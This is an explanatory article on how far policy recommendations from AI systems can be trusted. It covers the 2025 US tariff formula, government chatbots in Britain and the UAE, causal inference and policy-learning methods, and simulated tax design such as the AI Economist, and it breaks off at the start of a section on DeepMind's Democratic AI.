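# Policy recommendations from AI systems: how far they can be trusted and who answers for them

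## What does it mean for an AI system to recommend a policy?

A policy recommendation from an AI system is a statement that a government should take a particular course of action, such as setting a tax at a certain rate, funding a school programme or dropping a regulation. Governments have long taken such advice from civil servants, economists, consultants and lobbyists. Officials in several countries now also get some of it from software, mainly language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Their advice concerns general rules, whereas some other automated systems decide whether a particular person gets a benefit or a visa. It has no effect until an adopting official, meaning a minister or public servant with the authority to act, accepts it. Much of the debate about AI advice concerns what that official can check and has to answer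 for.

A suspected case from the United States shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI advice played any part in a policy. On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered "reciprocal" tariffs, import taxes whose rates varied by country. Some very poor countries that buy little from America got high rates. Observers soon worked out the formula, which divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country and, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn relayed, halves the result. If the United States imports $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $60 billion, the deficit is $40 billion, the ratio is 40% and the tariff is 20%.

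The White House objected to this account and published a grander formula:

tariff rate = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports respond to prices, and φ is how much of a tariff passes through into import prices. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set ε to 4 and φ to 0.25. Their product is 1, so they cancel out and leave the deficit divided by imports, as Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out.

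Meanwhile, users of the social network X had asked chatbots about the problem. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave these users a version of the same formula when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits and put the country on "an even playing field".

The tariffs match a simple formula that several chatbots produce on request, but this doesn't show that anyone in the administration asked a chatbot. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the president's Council of Economic Advisers when he defended the numbers. A person with a spreadsheet could also reach the formula unaided. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation but found some ordinary economics in it, in that tariffs raise prices, higher prices reduce purchases, and smaller purchases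 of foreign goods narrow the deficit. The people who tested the chatbots also already knew the answer they were looking for and put the word "easy" in the question. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch uses the case to introduce the problem of chatbots in government, but he concedes that the claim that a chatbot was involved is "unprovable" (*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, 2026).

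The caveats in the chatbots' answers matter whichever story is true. Grok's answer, according to Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, included a warning about the assumption that tariffs directly reduce imports. If an official did copy the formula from a chatbot, the caveats were dropped before it was published. *President Trump's tariff formula makes no economic sense*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, also argues that an error in the published formula made foreign countries' tariffs look four times as high, and so inflated the American rates too. The president changed the rates many times afterwards. The last presidential action listed in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* is an order of 20 February 2026 titled "Ending Certain Tariff Actions", which he issued on the same day as a temporary import surcharge under a different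 law.

### Predicting, recommending, deciding

The tariff formula conflates three acts: predicting, recommending and deciding. A prediction states what will happen, for example that a 20% tariff on a country's goods will cut imports by a certain amount. A recommendation needs both a prediction and an objective, which is the quantity the adviser is trying to maximize or minimize. The objective behind the published formula was a trade balance of zero with each country, and this choice largely determined the recommended tariffs. An economist who accepted every number in the formula but cared about consumer prices could recommend no tariff at all. A decision is an exercise of authority. In this case the president made it by signing an executive order, which no formula or adviser had the authority to do.

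People can argue openly about an objective that a minister states, but fluent advice can promote an objective without stating it. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned in early 2025 that an official who drafts a paper with a language model may not notice that the draft puts some political principles above others, and may end up recommending something that conflicts with the minister's own views (*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*). Even a summary can favour some objectives over others, because a chatbot can list three options and leave out a fourth without any sign to the reader that it existed.

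The prediction in a policy recommendation concerns a treatment effect, which is the difference between the outcome with the policy and what the outcome would have been without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a school, for example, either gets a tutoring programme or does not.

Suppose a ministry has 200 schools and enough money to tutor pupils in 100 of them. It lets schools volunteer. At the end of the year, pupils in the volunteer schools average 56 points on a test and pupils in the others average 50. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with tutoring, because an energetic head teacher is more likely to volunteer and also more likely to run a school with good results. This is called confounding, a misleading link between policy and outcome caused by something that affects both.

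Now suppose the ministry instead runs a randomised trial, choosing the schools by lot. The two groups will then have roughly equal numbers of energetic heads, so they differ only by chance and by the tutoring. If the tutored schools average 54 and the others 52, the estimated treatment effect is 2 points, and the other 4 points in the first comparison came from the heads.

A two-point gain on an unfamiliar test is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely an outcome varies. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average. If that range is 10 points either side of the average, the SD is 10 and the two-point tutoring effect is 0.2 SD. That would move a pupil from the middle of the untutored group to above about 58% of it. A ministry can use SDs to compare the size of a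 reading programme's effect with that of a job scheme, but not to determine which is worth more.

The average gain would also be 2 points if tutoring added 4 points in half the schools and nothing in the rest. A ministry that knew which schools benefited could fund tutoring only there and get the same average gain for half the money.

### Three kinds of system

Some programs use past data to learn a rule for deciding where a policy should apply. The data is a table with a row for each school (or person, or district) and columns for its characteristics, the policy it received and what happened next. An analyst chooses the outcome to maximise and the form of the rule, for example "tutor every school where more than a certain share of pupils are poor and classes exceed a certain size". The program estimates what the rule would have achieved with each possible set of cut-offs, and returns the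 best version. The rule is precise, and if it is short, an official can read and challenge it. But if energetic heads volunteered for tutoring in the past, and no column records their energy, the program will wrongly include their effect on results in the estimated effect of tutoring. Data-driven methods can also be applied to public budgets. Research on Colombia cited in Political Quarterly found that a better allocation of only 10% of public funds improved the government's performance against its targets by up to 50%, though a government should not budget for a gain that large because it is the maximum.

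Other policies have too little history to learn from. No country, for example, has tried more than a few of the possible income-tax schedules. Researchers instead simulate a society of people who work, earn, spend and pay tax, and who change their behaviour when the tax changes. A second program, acting as the government, sets a tax schedule, measures the resulting income and inequality, and adjusts the schedule, often many thousands of times, until its score stops rising. The designers must define this score beforehand, perhaps as total income combined with some measure of equality, so the objective is at least explicit. The resulting policy is good for the simulated people, but whether it would be good for real people depends on how closely the simulated people resemble them.

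Language models can write policy advice without a table or a simulation. An official types a question, perhaps attaches some documents, and gets back a list of options, a digest of the evidence, or a draft briefing with a preferred course. The model builds its answer word by word from patterns in the text it learnt from. It can do this for any subject within seconds, which neither of the other methods can match. But the answer need not rest on any estimate of a treatment effect, and the objective is whatever the question suggests, such as "easy" and "an even playing field" in the tariff test.

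### What governments use now

Language models dominate recent reports of AI in policy work, and Britain's use of them is the best documented. Its government's Incubator for AI built Redbox, a chatbot that let civil servants summarise, question and redraft documents, including sensitive ones that they could not put into a publicly available AI service. The Institute for Government reported that Redbox had more than 1,000 users in early 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology officially recorded 2,000 users in February, rising by about 150 a week, and 7,000 documents processed that month. By the summer, Marsh reports, Redbox had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week.

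Most of the tasks in the official record are clerical, such as tidying notes, shortening speeches and grouping ideas into themes. But at a civil service festival in 2024, the developers came closer to recommendation when they had Redbox analyse a document on the problems of the National Grid, Britain's electricity network, and then summarise a regulator's ideas for improving it. The Institute for Government saw this as a sign of a wider trend of officials using language models to pull evidence together and suggest an intervention that would achieve a goal. DSIT's written position was that Redbox was not part of any decision-making process and that users were responsible for checking its answers. A footer under every answer carried a reminder that language models make mistakes.

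The government began winding down Redbox in October 2025, at or near the height of its use. It did so because departments had already paid for Microsoft packages that included similar tools, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, which summarises an official release. The minister Ian Murray confirmed the closure by letter in 2026, along with that of Parlex, a tool for searching parliamentary debates, giving as the reason that widely available platforms had overtaken several of the pilots (Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026)). Marsh lists the successors as Google's Gemini in the Cabinet Office, ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants at the Ministry of Justice, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, free of charge, in many departments.

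One branch of Redbox survived at the Department for Business and Trade, which had adapted the code for two years and now runs it as DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes the system. Its Submissions Checker looks for unclear argument and thin evidence in papers that officials are about to send to ministers, and one policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes". Here a person writes the recommendation and the software checks it for weaknesses, which reverses the usual arrangement.

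Consult, which the government also kept, is used earlier in policymaking, to sort the public's replies to official consultations into themes. For a review of the water industry, it processed more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Neowin reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison favours the software, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. Consult doesn't recommend policies, but its choice of categories affects how ministers who read its themes see public opinion.

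There is less evidence elsewhere. Singapore's officials have Pair Chat, for research and drafting, and Ideathon, for generating ideas, with a setting that adjusts how creative the answers are. Switzerland has tested GovGPT, a government chatbot built on Meta's open Llama model. Marsh found repeated mentions of it in the Swiss press but none on official government websites. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on the bill for the "active pension", a scheme for people who work past retirement age. "It was astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording", he said. Of all these examples, Merz's comes closest to a policy recommendation at the top of a government, because the wording of a bill determines who qualifies and who pays. Nobody outside the chancellery can tell whether any of the AI's wording became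 law, and requests for ministers' chatbot records have mostly failed.

Departments may not know much about how their own staff use AI. Through a freedom of information request, Thomas found that the British Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the output (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). There is also political pressure to use AI more. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to Koopman's *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (2026).

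The United Arab Emirates has done this more openly and on a larger scale. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, executive procedures and public services (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*). On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved an "AI Adviser" made up of 32 specialised assistants, with a wider brief than the AI system to which Albania gave the title of minister. The assistants will assess the likely impact of policies and laws, review practice in other countries, give ministers recommendations and follow up on ministers' decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

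In November Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary general of the Emirati Cabinet, described a "legislative intelligence" system, due in 2027, that will look for gaps in the law, propose drafts for specialists to review, and follow the effects of new laws in real time. The government expects it to speed up the legislative cycle by as much as 70% (Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026)). Under this plan, software would make both the predictions and the recommendations, and people would review them and decide. The 70% target doesn't measure whether the laws will be any better, and a faster cycle could leave the specialists with less time for each draft.

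### Compared with what?

How worrying this looks depends on how well governments make policy without AI. Laura Gilbert, a former member of the Downing Street data science team who now directs AI work at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks they often make it badly. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), she writes that at best a team researches a policy for months, costs it, consults on it and listens to people who know the subject. At other times a minister comes in with a confident view that nobody in the room has the standing to correct. More than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" settle a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. In an earlier talk she cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts to argue that policy expertise often rests more on confidence than on accuracy (Pignataro, *Predicting the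 Future?*, 2026).

Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the service in two and handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, whose pay depended partly on whether those offenders committed new crimes. The ministry acted quickly, without a pilot and against the objections of probation staff. Two years later a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model could not work. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and no one could attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry could not properly measure the result it was paying for.

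The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. According to Gilbert, the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which more than cancelled the gain. The chief inspector called the system irredeemably flawed, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

Gilbert compares this with a much smaller case from April 2022, when the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". She could find no polling on whether the public minded the word, and the ministry seems to have ignored sixty years of research on how labels affect people who are trying to give up crime. She admits that no clean causal study shows that "resident" reduces reoffending, but she objects that nobody found the research, weighed it and made a judgement in the open.

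Gilbert is right that AI advice should have to be better than the way governments actually work, not perfect. Of her two cases, the prison directive supports the use of AI more strongly, since a language model can find and summarise a neglected literature in minutes and an official can then check the sources. Transforming Rehabilitation supports it less well because the ministry had already been warned. Its own probation staff objected, and Gilbert herself thinks that anyone working in the field could have explained what would go wrong. A chatbot with the same objection would only have added one more warning. The four men in Downing Street could also have worded their question to get the answer they wanted.

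A program that learns from past data would not have rescued the reform either, once it was under way. Such a program needs data on what happened after each policy, and to whom. For two years the ministry had no reoffending figures, and the figures it eventually got could not be used to tell which company had done well.

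## Can records of past policies show which policy would work best?

Even if a ministry has good records of past policies and what followed them, a program that learns from these records to forecast outcomes very accurately can still recommend the wrong policy. To recommend a policy, it has to estimate the treatment effect, meaning how much the policy itself would change the outcome, which it can forecast accurately without knowing.

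### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with two toy decisions. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and someone in a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision needs only a forecast, because umbrellas have no effect on the weather. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. In their algebra, a decision X and an outcome Y together determine a payoff, and the value of a little more X is

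change in payoff = ∂payoff/∂X + (∂payoff/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The quantity ∂payoff/∂X is how much the payoff changes with X at a given level of Y, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The quantity ∂Y/∂X is the treatment effect, or how much X changes Y. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on whether it rains, so the decision to carry one requires only a forecast. A rain dance is useful only if it makes rain more likely, so the decision to perform one requires an estimate of the treatment effect.

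Their real example concerns hip and knee replacements under Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people. An operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes painful months, so it is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on 3,305 facts from patients' earlier insurance claims to forecast who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest forecast risk. In their simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also force 38,533 patients who would have survived to wait, nearly four for each futile operation averted.

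A forecast is enough here because doctors already know what the operation does. Some government decisions also need only a forecast, such as how many school places to build for the children who will need them. But governments adopt most taxes, subsidies and regulations to change the outcome, so they also need to know what effect the policy would have.

Forecasts are also a poor guide to whom a policy should help. A common rule is to help the people with the worst predicted outcomes, which assumes that they have the most to gain. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested this assumption using trials with more than 53,000 community-college students in New York. Randomly chosen students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

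If the university could have reminded only half the students, picking those least likely to apply would have worked very poorly. The students who responded best had a moderate chance of applying without a reminder. Prioritizing them would have kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for choosing half at random. A program trained only on past applications could have predicted which students were least likely to apply, but not that reminders would do little for them.

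### A subsidy that seems to destroy jobs

Confounding can make a useful policy look harmful. In a hypothetical country with 100 regions, half have high unemployment and half have low. The government offers a job subsidy that each region can choose to adopt, and most of the high-unemployment regions do.

| Regions | Number that adopt | Employment with subsidy | Number that do not | Employment without subsidy |
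|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment | 40 | 60% | 10 | 55% |
| Low unemployment | 10 | 80% | 40 | 75% |

The subsidy adds 5 points to employment in both kinds of region. But the 50 adopters average 64%, since (40 × 60 + 10 × 80) / 50 = 64, while the other 50 regions average 71%, since (10 × 55 + 40 × 75) / 50 = 71. A system that compared only these averages would estimate that the subsidy lowers employment by 7 points and advise against it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

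The naive system's answer is fine as a forecast. If we know only that a region has the subsidy, 64% is the best guess for its employment. But it is a mistake to attribute the gap between 64% and 71% to the subsidy, because most regions that adopted it were already struggling. An analyst can find the 5-point effect by comparing high-unemployment regions only with each other, and doing the same for low-unemployment regions.

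This correction is easy with one confounder and two kinds of region, but real records may have dozens of relevant columns. The ministry may also want to know where a policy works best.

### Learning a rule from the records

Policy learning is the branch of statistics that deals with both problems. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Athey and Wager, 2021) presents an influential version. The method scores each case in the records by estimating the policy's effect in that case, then searches a list of permitted rules for the one that does best on those scores.

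In the simplest setting, the score for a region is

score = m₁ − m₀ + [(W − e) / (e × (1 − e))] × (Y − m)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the outcomes that the program predicts for such a region with and without the policy. Y is the actual outcome, and e is the estimated chance that a region of this kind adopts the policy. If the region adopted it, W is 1 and m is m₁; otherwise, W is 0 and m is m₀. The program makes each region's predictions from other regions' data, so that chance events in a region don't influence its own predictions.

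In the high-unemployment regions above, m₁ is 60, m₀ is 55 and e is 0.8. If a region with the subsidy reaches 62% employment, 2 points better than predicted, the fraction in the formula is 1.25 and the region's score is 5 + 1.25 × 2 = 7.5. If a region without the subsidy reaches 53%, 2 points worse than predicted, the fraction is −5 and the score is 5 + (−5) × (−2) = 15. A worse result without the subsidy raises the subsidy's estimated benefit. The correction is four times as large for this region because few such regions went without the subsidy, so each one that did has to represent more regions. Individual scores are very noisy, but their average is a good estimate of the treatment effect if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated chances of adoption are accurate.

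The program then picks the permitted rule with the highest average of

(2π(X) − 1) × score

where X stands for a region's characteristics and π(X) is 1 if the rule applies the policy there and 0 if not. The bracket is therefore +1 where the rule applies the policy and −1 where it doesn't. To see how this works, change the example so that the subsidy adds 8 points in high-unemployment regions and 2 in the others, and suppose the ministry values its cost at 5 points. After subtracting the cost, the average scores are +3 and −3. Subsidising every region gives (3 − 3) / 2 = 0, and so does subsidising none. Subsidising only the high-unemployment regions gives (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, so the program recommends that.

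Before the search begins, the ministry can limit the permitted rules, for example to those that ignore race and that an official can apply by asking two questions. In *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, a tutorial for medical researchers, Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) recommend first checking whether effects vary between people, and stopping if there is no credible sign that they do. They use data from an HIV trial to show that even a real difference between groups may be too faint to base a rule on.

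### What the method found in California

Athey and Wager tested their method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that gave people on welfare education and help with finding work. In a trial that began in 1988, counties randomly chose some registrants to admit at once and barred the rest until 1993. Researchers tracked everyone's income for nine years. The counties admitted different shares of people, from 50% to 86%, and average incomes without the programme also differed, from $640 to $1,040 a quarter. Athey and Wager pooled 19,170 people from four counties and left each person's county out of the data they gave the method. This recreated the confounding found in ordinary records, but they could still check the answer.

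A plain comparison put the effect of GAIN at $208 a quarter. When the computer program adjusted for 28 recorded characteristics, including education and past earnings, the estimate fell to $141. The check, which used each county's true admission rate, gave $146. The plain comparison was about 40% too high, and the adjustment removed nearly all of the error.

To choose a rule, they set a notional cost of $140 a quarter per person, so that admitting everyone would gain almost nothing. The program could use race, age and sex to correct for confounding, but the rule could not mention them. The best rule with two questions gained about $40 a quarter over admitting people by coin toss. They report this gain as $80, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of $28, but their formula measures the gap between following the rule and doing the exact opposite, which is twice the gain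 over a coin toss.

The rule also depended on which people were in the data. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, an earlier draft of the paper, Athey and Wager (2017) searched ten times for a rule based on one question, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time. Six of the searches produced a rule that selected high-school graduates, and four produced one that selected people with children. An official who saw only one of these results would have had no reason to suspect that the other was nearly as likely.

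### What the mathematics guarantees

Statisticians judge a method like this by its regret, the shortfall between the rule it finds and the best rule on the permitted list. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) suggests thinking of regret as a compensation bill. If the government had to compensate everyone it wrongly included or left out, the worst-case regret would be the most it might have to pay.

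Athey and Wager prove that, in large samples, the shortfall is at most of the order of

√(complexity of the permitted rules / number of cases)

Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many cases, and a longer list of permitted rules needs more data. This result is much more informative about how fast the shortfall shrinks than about how big it is. The bound in the published theorem is 60 times the standard error, multiplied by the square root of the list's complexity. For GAIN the standard error was about $26, so even the simplest list would have a guaranteed maximum of $1,560 a quarter, eleven times the effect of the programme. The real shortfall is surely much smaller, but the theorem does not prove that. The theorem also concerns the average over many possible samples, so, as Opocher stresses, its guarantee applies to the procedure and not to the particular recommendation that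 a minister receives.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both who got the policy and how things turned out.
- Every kind of case had some chance of getting the policy and some chance of going without.
- The policy in one place does not affect outcomes in another.
- The future cases resemble the recorded ones.

The assumption that the records are complete is the hardest to defend. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* says it is often unreasonable, because the people who made past decisions may have known things that nobody wrote down. Its example is a school programme that parents choose based partly on their child's abilities and behaviour, which the authorities cannot see. GAIN was an easier case because counties assigned people at random, so the only confounding came from pooling the counties' data.

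Human economists rely on similar assumptions and often recommend policies. Opocher found at least one policy recommendation in about 70% of the empirical papers that the American Economic Association's journals published over a decade.

### Would a chatbot notice?

An official is more likely to paste a table into a chatbot than to run a policy-learning program. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle the traps in such tables. The title refers to the textbook mistake of concluding that ice cream causes drowning because ice cream sales and drownings rise together, when hot weather increases both. The researchers built 75 artificial datasets with known true effects, covering 15 kinds of trap, including Simpson's paradox. Ten models answered questions about the data, either directly or after writing code to analyse it.

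The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the available marks without code and 43% with it. Code helped some models much more, raising GPT-4.1 from 25% to 37%. It hurt some small models, which wrote code that did not run.

Hints in the question affected o4-mini's score more than code did. In the easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question, the model is told what the confounder is and how to adjust for it, while in the hardest it is asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the traps, o4-mini's score without code fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 57% to 33%. A busy official's question will usually resemble the hardest version, because someone who knew enough to name the confounder would have little need to ask.

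The researchers also gave the models invented health data about a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" healthy and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink healthy every time. Each model was right in two cases out of four, the score expected from guessing. Policies also have flattering and unflattering names, so the same weakness could affect how a model reads data about a "jobs guarantee" or a "payroll levy".

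All ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do in late 2026. A current model may well spot the trap in the subsidy table without help. But no model can work out the subsidy's effect from a table that has no column for unemployment. Averages of 64% and 71% are equally consistent with a subsidy that adds 5 points and one that subtracts 7. Given such a table, a model would help most by asking how else the regions that adopted the subsidy differed from those that didn't.

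### Forty countries instead of 19,170 people

National policies are harder to learn from than programmes like GAIN, mainly because there are so few cases. Suppose 20 countries have a policy and 20 don't. Even if nothing else distinguishes the two groups, chance will typically move the difference between their averages by about 0.3 SD, more than the whole effect of the tutoring programme in the earlier example. By the square-root rule, the possible shortfall is about 22 times as large with 40 countries as with 19,170 people. Even that limit isn't guaranteed, because the theorem holds only for large samples. In one of Athey and Wager's simulations, where the effect changed abruptly between groups, the program didn't consistently find good rules until it had somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 cases.

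There are too few countries to adjust for many confounders by comparing similar countries. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a country has its own currency or a federal constitution, produce 1,024 possible combinations, and the world has about 200 countries. Most combinations would match no country, and hardly any would match both a country with the policy and one without it. The program would have to fill the gaps with a formula, and its recommendation would depend on that formula as much as on the data.

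Governments also tend to introduce several reforms at once. A new government may cut payroll taxes, introduce a job subsidy and loosen the rules on dismissal in its first year. If every country that tried the subsidy also made the other two changes, researchers cannot use the records to separate the three effects. The problem gets worse the longer an outcome takes to appear, because more other things change in the meantime. The GAIN figures, for example, needed nine years of income data, a longer period than most ministers spend in a job.

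Policies can also affect neighbouring regions. If a subsidy leads employers to move 100 jobs into a region from the one next door, comparing the two regions shows a difference of 200 jobs, even though the country has gained none. A system that relied on this comparison would recommend subsidies everywhere, which would leave no unsubsidised regions to draw jobs from.

### When people respond to the rule

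The economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper objection in 1976. Records show how people behaved under the old rules, and people change their behaviour when the rules change. He was criticising the use of statistical models to choose economic policy. In the data behind such models, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by allowing a little more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices. The extra jobs then disappear, and the pattern in the records no longer holds.

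A learned rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the program recommends the job subsidy for every region with unemployment above 8%, and the government announces this. Officials in a region at 7.9% have a reason to let unemployment rise a little, or to count it differently. Firms that planned to hire this year may wait until their region qualifies. The records contain none of this behaviour because they predate the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues, who otherwise favour forecasting, acknowledge that people change their behaviour when regulators or police change the algorithms they use to target monitoring.

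In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) defends prediction as a proper aim of economics but accepts that Lucas's critique still applies to it. He notes that machine-learning models adapted faster than traditional ones during disruptions such as the Covid-19 pandemic, because analysts could retrain them easily. Retraining is a good reply to the critique for forecasters, who can wait for new data, but it helps advisers less, because a minister needs to know, before changing a rule, how people will respond.

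The critique matters a great deal for taxes and benefits with sharp thresholds, where people can see the rule and profit from getting round it, but little for text reminders to students, who gain nothing by pretending to be forgetful.

### Better records

Governments can deal with many of these problems by producing better data. A randomised trial removes even the confounding from factors nobody recorded. It can also show how people respond to a new rule, if the trial applies the rule openly for long enough. But a trial in ten towns will miss effects that appear only at national scale, such as higher prices or jobs moving around the country. People may also respond differently to a two-year experiment than to a permanent law. Some policies, such as a country's exchange rate, can't be randomised at all.

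Where a lottery is impossible, researchers can sometimes use something close to one, called a natural experiment. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, so the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on either side of the border. They found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. Athey and Wager's method can use some kinds of natural experiment, provided that whatever decided who got the policy affected the outcome in no other way. That condition is usually open to argument. A natural experiment also tests only the policy that was tried, in the place and time where it was tried, so a comparison of two American states in 1992 is weak evidence about a minimum wage twice as high, or about one in another country.

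A staged roll-out is often the easiest option politically, because everyone gets the policy in the end. Few governments can introduce a programme everywhere at once, so someone has to go first, and the government can decide the order by lot. GAIN's delayed entry worked much like this. The Ministry of Justice could have done the same with its probation reform, by drawing lots for which areas moved to private companies first and comparing their reoffending with that in areas still waiting. The first figures would have taken two years to arrive, but some areas would still have had the old service when the warning signs appeared.

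The same methods can test the AI system itself. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that introducing a predictive system is itself a change of policy, and that governments should compare its results with what officials would have decided without it. Accuracy alone doesn't show that a system improves policy, because a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes this point about medicine, and it applies readily to ministries. If a system forecasts that a region's factories will close, and the ministry therefore refuses them a loan, they may close because they didn't get the loan, and the forecast will be counted as accurate. A ministry could instead give the system to half of its teams, chosen at random, and see whether the policies those teams recommend turn out better.

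## Can a system design policy in a simulated society, and who sets its goal?

When there are no records of a policy to learn from, researchers can test it on simulated people. The policy that performs best in the simulation depends on how the simulated people behave and on the objective the designers choose.

### A tax for ten workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy to design an income tax. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each worker's wellbeing falls with labour and rises with coins, but by less for each extra coin. At the start of each of ten tax years, a simulated planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

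The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program does more of whatever raised its score, so the workers' responses to tax are learned rather than programmed. Training both at once is unstable because each new tax changes how the workers can score best, and each change in their behaviour changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then with random taxes, and only then let the planner search for a good tax schedule.

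Some familiar behaviour emerged. Unskilled workers gathered materials and sold them to skilled builders. High earners learned to bunch their income into certain years, which lowered their total tax bill.

The researchers gave the planner one of two objectives. One was the average wellbeing of the workers, with more weight on those with low incomes. The other was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and

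equality = 1 − [N / (N − 1)] × Gini index

for N workers. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, and this version of equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

They compared the results with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate at each income level as

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on extra money for people above that income, a describes how incomes are spread at that level, and e (the elasticity) is how strongly earnings respond to tax. If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the rate is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%. If people respond half as strongly, the rate rises to about 55%.

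In a very simple economy, where 100 workers choose only how much to work, the planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the Saez formula. This is a good check on the planner because theory shows that the formula is optimal there. In the economy with trading and building, the planner outperformed the formula by 8% on weighted wellbeing and 12% on equality times productivity with four workers, and by 2% and 8.6% with ten.

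The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on the best builder led that builder to buy fewer materials, so the poorest workers earned less even though they didn't pay the higher rate. The comparison otherwise favored the Saez formula, because the researchers used the elasticity that worked best for it, about 3. An economist using the usual statistical method would have estimated 0.87.

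With four workers, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates in the brackets on either side. The best schedule also changed with the map and the number of workers. Zheng and colleagues concede that they can't explain these schedules intuitively, so a finance minister would find such a tax hard to defend in parliament.

The simulation leaves out most of a real economy. It has no firms, pensions or public services, and houses are the only product. Workers cannot emigrate or hide income, and they care only about their own coins and labour. The researchers set workers' skills so that incomes would be spread roughly as in the United States in 2018, but this doesn't show that the workers respond to tax as Americans do. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each new tax, but this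 is true only for the responses that the designers made possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the ranking of the taxes depends on there being no responses outside the model. A follow-up from the same project, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a proof of concept and advises against using its learned policies in real policymaking.

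### A rule that players voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to avoid choosing an objective themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained a system to find the rule for sharing money that would win the most votes.

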